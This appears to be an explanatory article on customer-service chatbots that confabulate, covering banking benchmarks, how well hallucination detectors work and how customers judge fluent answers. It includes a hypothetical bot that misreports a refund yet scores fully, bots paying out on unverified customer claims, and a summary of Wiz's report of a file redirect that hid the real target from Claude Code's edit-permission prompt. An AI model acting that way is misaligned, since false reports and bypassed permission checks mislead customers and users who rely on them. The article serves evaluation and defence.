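The first factor is 1 if the bank's database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the bot's actions, $A(\tau)$, include all the required ones. Neither factor measures what the bot told the customer. Under this formula, a shop's bot that refunded the kettle to a gift card and told the customer to expect the money in their bank account would get full marks. False statements can still make a bot fail the task indirectly, for example when the simulated customer acts on a bad recommendation and opens the wrong account.

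Some newer tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page also describes the firm's version of a legal benchmark, in which graders compare work with its source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. With a similar rule, customer service scores would show much more about confabulation.

### Searching a bank's documents

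In the original τ-bench, the bot starts with the company's policy in its input, but in the banking test it starts with none of the bank's rules and has to search for them. Some of its tools are also mentioned only in the documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that this is closer to most real deployments, since companies have internal information that was never in a model's training text.

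The tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, far more than the kettle question would. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bot to freeze a bank card, but the bot should cancel it instead because of the rules for that card and its recent transactions.

The best score on a single try in March 2026 was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. The best pass^4, the share of tasks solved on all four tries, was 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. With the right documents in the input, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 39.7% on one try and 26.8% on all four. With the whole collection of nearly 200,000 tokens in the input, the best score was about 12%, lower than the same GPT model achieved by searching. A company therefore can't avoid the retrieval problem by pasting in its entire help site.

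The choice of model also affected the search, because the models write their own queries and decide when to stop. With the same search system, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and then grouped the explanations. These are the four groups they describe:

| Failure | Approximate share | Example |
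|---|---|---|
| Poor search and unwarranted assumptions | 23% | The bot assumes that a question about referral bonuses concerns credit cards |
| Products that affect one another | 14.5% | The bot recommends a savings account for its bonus when another account pays more |
| Wrong order of steps | 5% | The bot files a dispute first, which blocks the customer's request for a higher credit limit |
| Too much trust in the customer | 4% | The customer says the bank has approved a dispute, and the bot pays out without checking |

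The shares are rough, since models wrote the explanations, and they cover only about half of the failures. But they show that most of these failures are not confabulation in any simple sense. A bot can file a dispute too early without saying anything false, for example. The closest case to confabulation is the referral question, where the customer asks which account has the highest bonus and the bot names a credit card without looking at the documents on other accounts. If another account pays more, the bot has given a specific false answer when the correct one was in a document it never opened.

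Only two of the 97 tasks directly test whether a bot admits that information is missing. These two tasks are also why bots with no documents scored about 2% rather than zero.

Scores on the banking test have roughly doubled since March, though some of the rise may come from revisions to the test. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best model still fails about half of the requests, while models of the same generation handle most of the retail and airline tasks. The main difference is that in the banking test, models have to find the rules.

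### Error rates in real use

Independent error rates for bots that serve real customers are scarce, and none of the figures above is one. The rates LinkedIn published for its support bot came from the company's own simulations. Press reports don't provide such rates either. In Fortune, the head of a security company says that the payments firm Klarna went back on replacing all its human agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. Even if that is right, an error rate can't be calculated from complaints, because customers who believed a false answer aren't counted.

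An audit would take a random sample of real answers and have people compare each one with the rules in force that day. The sample would need to be large. A bot with an error rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of showing no errors in a sample of 500, yet at 100,000 answers a month it would give about 600 false answers a month. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no errors. The auditors would also have to keep the passages retrieved for each answer, so that they could tell whether the bot confabulated or repeated an outdated page.

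A case from 2026 shows how little an outsider can tell without such records. In February the security firm Wiz reported a weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to Wiz's *GhostApproval*, a file in a project could secretly point to another file elsewhere on the user's computer, and the prompt asking permission to edit named only the harmless one. Anthropic replied the next day that the problem was outside the product's "current threat model", meaning the dangers it is supposed to guard against, because the user had chosen to trust the folder and approved the edit.

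In July, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added a warning about such files on 5 February, nine days before the report. In its February reply, Anthropic had therefore rejected the problem as out of scope, although its engineers had already worked on it. Anthropic also said that a later refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage software, which sorts incoming reports.

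The evidence doesn't establish that this was a confabulation. Anthropic described only the refusal to comment as automatic, and Wiz doesn't report who wrote the February reply or whether a language model was involved. The stated reason may have been accurate, since a company can add a warning about something it doesn't formally promise to prevent. The dates are also a little puzzling, because Wiz lists a version released after the warning as affected.

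If a bot wrote the February reply, the most likely explanation is that its documents included the general policy on threats but not the note about a change made the week before.

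## Why detectors miss fluent wrong answers

A detector tries to catch false answers before they reach customers. It scores each answer, for example by how confident the model is or how well its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, and flags those that look suspect. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

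No detector measures truth directly. Each relies on something that usually accompanies a right answer, and a confabulation can have that too.

### Wording

"Our returns period is 21 days" and "Our returns period is 60 days" are equally well written because they differ only in the number, the one part the model may not have learned.

False answers may read a little better than true ones. *Confabulation* used a classifier trained on Reddit posts to score how much a reply resembles a story, from 0 to 1. In three collections of dialogues, hallucinated replies scored higher on average than truthful ones (0.62 vs. 0.52, 0.66 vs. 0.56, and 0.66 vs. 0.64). Replies with more narrative also tended to be more coherent.

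These differences are too small and uncertain to build a detector on. In the first collection, people rather than models wrote the original replies. In the third, ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated replies, but the gap is only 0.02, while scores within each group typically varied by about 0.15. The link between narrative and coherence was statistically clear but explained almost none of the variation in coherence, so a style checker could not use it to find an invented refund rule.

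### Token probability

The model's own probabilities look more promising, since a model that lacks a fact might be expected to spread its probability over several candidates. The usual measure averages the log-probability of the $n$ tokens in an answer:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Taking $e^{\bar{\ell}}$ turns this back into a typical probability per token.

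For Qwen3-1.7B on the ConfabQA questions, Kazei found an average log-probability per token of about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86. The two groups overlap heavily between −0.2 and −0.05, so no cut-off separates them well. The most confident confabulations had a probability of about 0.95 per token, higher than the average correct answer. In one, the model named Konrad Adenauer as West Germany's chancellor from 1969 to 1974, but Willy Brandt held the office then. In another, it said that Jean-Pierre Jeunet directed *Three Colors: Blue*, which is by Krzysztof Kieślowski.

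One reason detectors miss fluent wrong answers is that averaging token probabilities over a reply can hide a low probability for the token that matters, because the well-learned words around it have high probabilities. Suppose a reply about refunds has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99. If it gives the remaining token, the number of days, a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean for the reply is 0.985. If it gives the number a probability of only 0.3, the mean is still 0.933.

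A detector could check the least likely token in an answer, but that token may just be an unusual choice of word. The model splits probability between "You have 60 days" and "We accept returns for 60 days", although they mean the same thing. The model can also give a false number a high probability, as it might with a common limit such as 30 days.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) found no useful difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer over many passes rather than writing from left to right. Its average confidence on trivia questions was 0.951 when it was right and 0.950 when it was wrong.

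### Stated confidence

An operator can also prompt any model for a confidence score with each answer, even a rented model that returns only text. Ideally the scores would be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, and published their analysis plan beforehand. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year from the person's sex and current age, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. A question about a rule the model has never seen is hard in this sense, so a model's stated confidence is probably least reliable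 on the questions where it is most likely to confabulate.

Some newer models do better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% scores

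$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model of the kind a company might choose to save money. A multiple-choice test also gives the model plausible alternatives to weigh, which a customer's question doesn't.

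In *MSQA* (2026), most models answering open questions about particular countries and cultures were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers newer models from six companies and reports that 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, though a provisional re-scoring lowers that share to about half. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90–100 for nearly all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

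Even good calibration wouldn't be enough to catch wrong answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant confidence score can be perfectly calibrated. If a bot is right 90% of the time and attaches "90% sure" to every reply, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly but doesn't help identify the 10% of replies that are wrong.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high overall, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. A company could use figures like these by checking a sample of answers to find out how often those rated 95% likely to be right are correct.

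The confidence a model states may have little to do with its internal signs of error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state nearly full confidence whether they are right or wrong, although their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that models represent calibration and stated confidence along unrelated directions in the hidden state. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models stated high confidence in wrong answers and near-zero confidence when they declined to answer, so the figure added little to the words "I don't know".

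### Semantic entropy

Instead of asking the model how sure it is, a detector can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the words would not work, because a model can give one answer in many forms. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings in three steps:

1. The software samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, changing only the random seed.
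2. A language model sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The software adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

If $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

If the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for $P(c \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

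Suppose the kettle shop's bot has no returns page in its input. Out of ten sampled replies, five give a limit of 30 days, three give 14 days and two give 60 days. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The minimum is zero and the maximum for ten answers, when all of them differ, is about 2.30. A score of 1.03 would be a good reason to withhold the reply. It doesn't identify the right answer, which in this case is the least common of the three.

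If all ten replies say 30 days, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is zero because $\ln 1 = 0$. Ten correct replies would get the same score. Semantic entropy measures whether the model's answers vary, so it cannot flag a false answer that the model gives every time.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, which was good for the time, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over word sequences, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the hidden state, and 0.698 for a method in which the model judges its own answer. The models, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now very old. The researchers also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. Most support bots do have such passages.

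The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software counted two meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation. A help desk would have the same problem with "30 days" and "30 days from delivery", which may or may not be the same rule.

Long replies take more work to check because they contain several claims. For short biographies by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it takes a lot of computing for a single customer service email.

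### Wrong answers that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well several kinds of detector catch repeated errors and varying ones, using four models and two sets of questions. They counted an error as repeated, or self-consistent, if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

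| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Every method did worse on repeated errors, and semantic entropy, otherwise one of the best, did no better than chance. Its score sometimes fell below 0.5 because right answers occasionally vary a little, while repeated errors, by definition, do not.

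That definition makes the result for semantic entropy partly circular, since the researchers picked out errors that agree and then tested a method that looks for disagreement. Darshan and colleagues found raw figures much like those of Tan and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.34–0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80–0.96 for varying ones. To address the circularity, they then kept the same two groups of errors but used other measures, such as how many words the full replies share. The gap shrank to 0.08–0.29 but remained for all four models and all three sets of questions. So repeated errors are harder to detect, though the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

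Repeated errors are also common, making up 59–77% of all errors in three of the models and 16–30% in the fourth, Dream 7B. These shares may be slightly too high, because Darshan and colleagues sampled only three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if two of them matched. When Tan and colleagues compared models of 1 to 72 billion weights, errors that varied between answers became much rarer with size, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

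Invented company rules may be especially likely to recur when a question is asked again, because a common rule is the obvious guess each time. Sampling Sam's answer again might well have produced the same one-device rule.

### Text similarity

Some detectors use an encoder instead of repeated sampling or the model's probabilities. An encoder is a program that turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, and GOV.UK Chat's search uses one too. The detector checks whether the answer's numbers are close to those that good answers to the question usually have.

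*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) explains why detectors that use text encoders often miss fluent wrong answers. Developers train encoders to place texts that share a subject and vocabulary close together, whether or not the texts are true. An encoder therefore places "Sydney" about as close as "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital.

A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín paired each false answer with a verified one of similar length. A detector had to pick the true answer from each pair by its closeness to the question. With four encoders, it was right 69–78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT, the same method was right 88–97% of the time.

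Marín attributes the difference to traces that a model leaves when instructed to write something false. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to write false answers to the same 212 questions, its answers were about as hard to detect as the human ones and even closer to the true answers. HaluEval may be an easy benchmark. Either way, a vendor's success rate on HaluEval would be a poor guide to a detector's performance on a help desk.

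Detection varied widely by subject. It was 87.8% in fields where false answers tend to bring in vocabulary from other subjects, as when someone who doesn't know how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works describes protein folding instead. In technical fields where answers follow a fixed template, it was only 56.9%. False answers about financial rules also keep the right vocabulary. One included a made-up flat 15% tax on withdrawals from an American retirement account, but all its terms belonged to the subject. Refund policies are similar, and an answer that changes only the number of days would probably be almost undetectable.

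On 817 questions about popular misconceptions, similarity scores tended to be higher for false answers than for true ones, with an AUROC of 0.365. A classifier trained to recognise whether one text follows from another did even worse, at 0.311. Both methods gave higher scores to short, confident misconceptions than to the true answers, which tend to be longer and more cautious. The study is small, and all 212 human answers came from one English speaker, so its exact percentages may not apply to other writers.

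If the bot has documents, software can compare the answer's distance from the document with its distance from the question. This can catch an answer that ignores the returns page, since such an answer will often lie closer to the question. But it can miss an answer that copies the page and writes 30 days instead of 60, because that answer will still lie close to the page.

### Internal probes

In Tan and colleagues' comparison, probes were the best method for detecting repeated errors. They also need little extra compute, because the model computes its hidden state anyway. But a probe has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and it may not work as well on new subjects. For repeated errors, training on a different set of questions lowered the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.69–0.79. Kazei found that how well a probe transfers depends on the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe kept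 about 81% of its advantage on another set of questions, but in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the advantage collapsed.

Probes are also easy to overrate. Kazei's probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness on ConfabQA hardly better than a classifier that saw only the question and its labels, although the one for Llama 3.2 3B had a clear advantage on two other sets of questions. Tan and colleagues include no such classifier in their comparison, so some of their probes' success may come from recognising hard questions. A help desk could still use a probe that only recognises hard questions to flag those the model is likely to get wrong, but the probe could not tell a true refund limit from a false one given in reply to the same question.

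The larger obstacle for most companies is access to the model's hidden state. A company that rents a model usually receives only text and perhaps token probabilities. To get a score based on the hidden state, it would have to run an open model on its own machines or rely on the developer to provide one.

### A second model as judge

A language model can also judge whether an answer is right. It is cheapest to use the model that wrote the answer, but that model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Michael and colleagues showed their 11 models ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and the models tended to be too confident that the answers were right.

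A model can grade its own answers leniently even when it is given the correct ones. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its replies to all 784 questions with the reference answers supplied, then had a Gemini research tool with web search grade the same replies. The two disagreed on 102. In 45 of these, Qwen accepted an answer that Gemini marked wrong, and the reverse happened only seven times.

Using a different model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden state, and combined its score with that of the probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A large second model from another developer worked best,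 but even one with 3 billion weights improved the result.

The 9.6% comes from science or trivia questions with established answers, and it may be too optimistic for company rules. Two models that have never seen a shop's returns page could easily both guess 30 days. A judge for a support bot therefore needs the shop's documents so it can check whether a passage supports each claim, as GPT-4.1 did in LinkedIn's simulations. This should catch an invented 21-day limit even if the bot repeats it every time, but not a limit copied from last year's page.

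The judge also has to reread all the passages, which adds computation and delay to every answer. Semantic entropy takes much more computation. Writing ten samples takes about ten times as much as writing one answer, and if all ten differ in meaning, sorting them means comparing 45 pairs in both directions, or 90 comparisons.

### Fourteen methods on two models

Most studies count all wrong answers together, so it is hard to tell which kinds a detector catches. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and reported the results separately for confabulations, semantic illusions (errors that some rewording or change of settings corrects) and expressed uncertainty.

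When the instructions asked only for an answer, the 14 methods together detected confabulations 6% less often than semantic illusions. The next table covers the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that a method turned into right answers.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
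| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

When the test conditions included permission to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. The permission affected how Kim and colleagues labelled the errors, but not the detectors, which saw only the original questions in both cases. Most of the former confabulations were relabelled as expressed uncertainty, and only the most persistent ones kept the label. The detectors missed roughly a third of the two groups combined, about the same as before.

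The detectors also gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, averaging 0.57, compared with 0.42 for both confabulations and semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues conclude that many methods presented as hallucination detectors mostly find answers in which the model already admits doubt. A company could test such a detector, see it flag a good share of wrong answers, and still learn little about how well it catches confident ones. The labels weaken this conclusion somewhat because they apply to questions rather than single answers. An answer that the detector flagged may therefore have been confident and false, and catching it would be useful to a customer.

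Methods that measure uncertainty from an answer's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no words of doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal state found the most confabulations, and those that compare several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions, where the right answer sometimes appears.

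Correcting a confabulation is much harder because the model lacks the right answer. Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a meaningful rate, about 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that even this rate was low because the added material often did not include the missing fact.

These results come from two fairly small models answering trivia and other factual questions without documents. The 50.4% miss rate is an average across only seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some did far better and others far worse. It also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero. The difference in correction rates is more reliable because it held for both models and both ways of labelling.

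### Checks for a false refund rule

The right check for the kettle shop depends on how the false answer arises. These pairings of checks and causes are inferences from the studies above, none of which tested refund policies.

| False reply | Most useful check | Why other checks may fail |
|---|---|---|
| An invented limit that changes from run to run | Semantic entropy | Each reply is fluent and may come with high stated confidence |
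| The same invented limit every time | A different model that compares the reply with the returns page, or a probe | Repeated samples agree |
| A bank refund that no retrieved page mentions | A different model that checks every claim against the passages | The reply stays close to the page in subject and vocabulary |
| Last year's 30-day limit, copied from an old page | A comparison with the rules now in force | The samples agree and the page supports the reply |

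Token probability and stated confidence are easy to add to any of these, and with a well-calibrated model they may help to rank doubtful answers. Neither is enough on its own to justify treating an answer as correct.

A judge with Anysphere's documents might have stopped Sam's email, assuming no page mentioned a one-device rule. It would have needed instructions to reject any claim without a supporting passage. If it had only checked whether the rule sounded reasonable for a software subscription, it could easily have approved the email.

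## How customers judge a fluent answer

When a false answer passes every automatic check, the customer has to decide whether to believe it. Most customers are badly placed to do this because they ask about things they don't know, such as a refund limit, and so have nothing to compare the answer with. They would normally check a company's rule with the company itself, but the bot already answers in the company's name.

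### What the usual cues indicate

A customer who doesn't already know the answer has to judge it by cues such as fluent wording, specific detail, a quick reply, a confident tone and the standing of whoever is answering. These cues work fairly well with people, because a shop assistant who doesn't know the refund limit will often hesitate or ask someone.

A cue is informative only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

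$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a shop assistant and a bot are both right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1 (all figures are invented). If the assistant sounds sure in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a sure tone triples the odds that an answer is right to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the bot sounds sure in 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A customer who trusts the bot's sure tone as much as the assistant's will be 92% confident in an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

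The same applies to detail and speed. A model adds invented details as easily as real ones, and it takes about as long to write "21 days" as "60 days". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) sorts 18 experiments on how people use AI advice by type of cue, and does not list reply speed among the cues. It describes the effect of a company's branding as understudied. Most of the experiments used general chatbots or simulated advice, so if a company's name adds to people's trust, the experiments understate the problem for support bots.

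*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. It suggests that people rely on these cues most when they are short of time, as a customer trying to return a product during a lunch break might be.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers and explanations. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the model was right, without seeing the probability the model had assigned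 to its answer.

The table compares the two sets of probabilities by AUROC, for the participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Answers | Model's own probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants did only slightly better than guessing. The models' probabilities were a useful indicator of error, but the explanations did not convey that information to readers.

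Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% right, so people used to better results would have overestimated them. The choice of questions would not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

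A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64–115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24–34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But long explanations didn't help them spot wrong answers any better than the bare statement did (AUROC of 0.54 and 0.57, respectively). The invented 21-day limit on kitchen appliances would therefore probably be more convincing if it included "for hygiene reasons", although the phrase adds no evidence.

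The models in these experiments are old. Current models are right more often, so high confidence in a typical answer is now easier to justify. But greater accuracy doesn't help a customer recognise the wrong answers, and a customer who has had twenty good answers from a bot has less reason to check the next one.

### Small errors and large ones

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice small errors and whether search results help. Each of 560 participants in the United States read three true, three slightly false and three very false answers to general questions. The researchers had asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write the false ones. One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer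 from 1 to 5.

| Group | True | Slightly false | Very false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, the slightly false answers scored only 0.32 points below the true ones. Even the very false answers averaged about the middle of the scale. Participants who enjoyed analytical thinking gave lower ratings to the very false answers than other participants did, but not to the slightly false ones. A refund rule that is wrong only in the number of days is probably closer to the slightly false answers, which are harder to spot.

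Search results lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer, and running one's own search also raised the ratings of true ones. Slightly false answers still scored above the midpoint, even when about 91% of the searches had found a correct answer. The ratings don't show how many people caught each error, because an average of 3.4 could come from a few people who were certain the answer was false and many who noticed nothing.

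Customers using a real help desk probably notice less than these participants did, because Nahar and colleagues asked the participants to judge accuracy and made one group search. A customer is trying to get a refund, and according to research Blanchard and colleagues cite, people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

### Answers that express doubt

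A bot could provide the prompt itself by saying when it is unsure. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, participants had much less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure", with "somewhat sure" in between. People understand such wording, but whether it improves their judgement depends on which answers the bot attaches it to.

Steyvers and colleagues studied this with a rule that ties the wording $s$ to the model's probability $p$ for its answer, using two cut-offs, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

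$$
s = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}
$$

The researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording a participant saw matched this rule. In that subset, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than those who had seen ordinary explanations. This simulation used ratings already collected, so nobody used a bot that followed the rule throughout.

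The participants who answered exam questions also had to choose their own answers, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these choices more accurate. They had better information about which of the model's answers to doubt, but they didn't know the right ones. A customer can more easily check a doubtful answer if the reply also links to the returns page or offers a phone number.

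Hedging every reply would only lower trust, because customers still wouldn't know which answers to check. Suppose 10 out of 100 refund answers are false. If the bot hedges on all 100, customers have to check all of them to find the false ones. If it hedges on 20 that include 7 of the false ones, checking those 20 catches most of the errors. But the bot then says "I am sure" with the other three, which makes them more convincing than before. Those three would often include errors that the model repeats with high confidence, which automatic detectors also tend to miss.

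Sources seem more useful than explanations. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or contained a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and they also reduced follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. The benefit of a source depends on someone opening it, since a bot can support a claim about a bank refund with a link to a page that doesn't mention refunds.

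### General warnings

Many companies instead put a permanent notice under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes. The notice is the same for true and false answers, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1. The notice can make customers more cautious about the bot in general, but it can't help them tell which answers are false.

Most of the experiments support this. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Kıyak and others gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and the warning did not change how far the students followed the advice. Spearing and others found that directing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. However, Nahar and colleagues refer to an earlier experiment of theirs in which warnings helped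 people tell hallucinated answers from genuine ones. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the effects are weak and mixed overall, which seems fair.

More specific warnings may work better. The review also covers work by Cabrera and others, in which people in three kinds of task caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that people who learned a model's failure patterns were better at anticipating its errors, but that the people and the model together did not become more accurate. A shop could warn customers that its bot is unreliable about gift cards, but it would first have to discover the problem, and it could then also fix it by writing the missing page on gift cards.

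The label Cursor puts on its AI-written support emails is a general notice. If Sam's email had carried one, customers would have had a reason to ask for a human reply, but the label would also have appeared on every correct AI-written email.

### Noticing an error and reacting to one

Studies of how customers "respond to hallucinations" often don't separate whether customers notice that an answer is false from what they do once they know. The distinction matters because a company's customers could be very unforgiving of errors but hardly ever notice one.

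*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study from August 2026 led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers first interviewed 25 people who had come across false AI output while shopping online. They then had 590 English-speaking consumers in 15 countries read a short scenario in which an AI shopping assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with hallucinated information. Participants rated how far the assistant had violated their expectations, with an average of 4.48 for the hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 for the accurate one.

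In the researchers' statistical model, people whose expectations were violated became more sceptical and more inclined to check. They then thought the assistant less competent and trusted it less. Those whose trust fell most were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more likely to criticise it to others. After accounting for this change in trust, the researchers found no significant direct link between the false advice and these intentions. A notice about the system, shown to some participants, did not significantly soften their reaction to a false recommendation.

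Nordqvist doesn't report whether the scenario told participants that the advice was wrong. If it did, the 4.48 measures how disappointed they were after being told, and if it didn't, the score shows that they noticed the error themselves. The first reading seems more likely to me, because the gap is so wide and Nahar and colleagues' participants barely distinguished slightly false answers from true ones. But the two studies used different questions and scales, and the false recommendation may have been obviously wrong. Nordqvist also measured what people in a self-selected sample said they would do, not what they bought.

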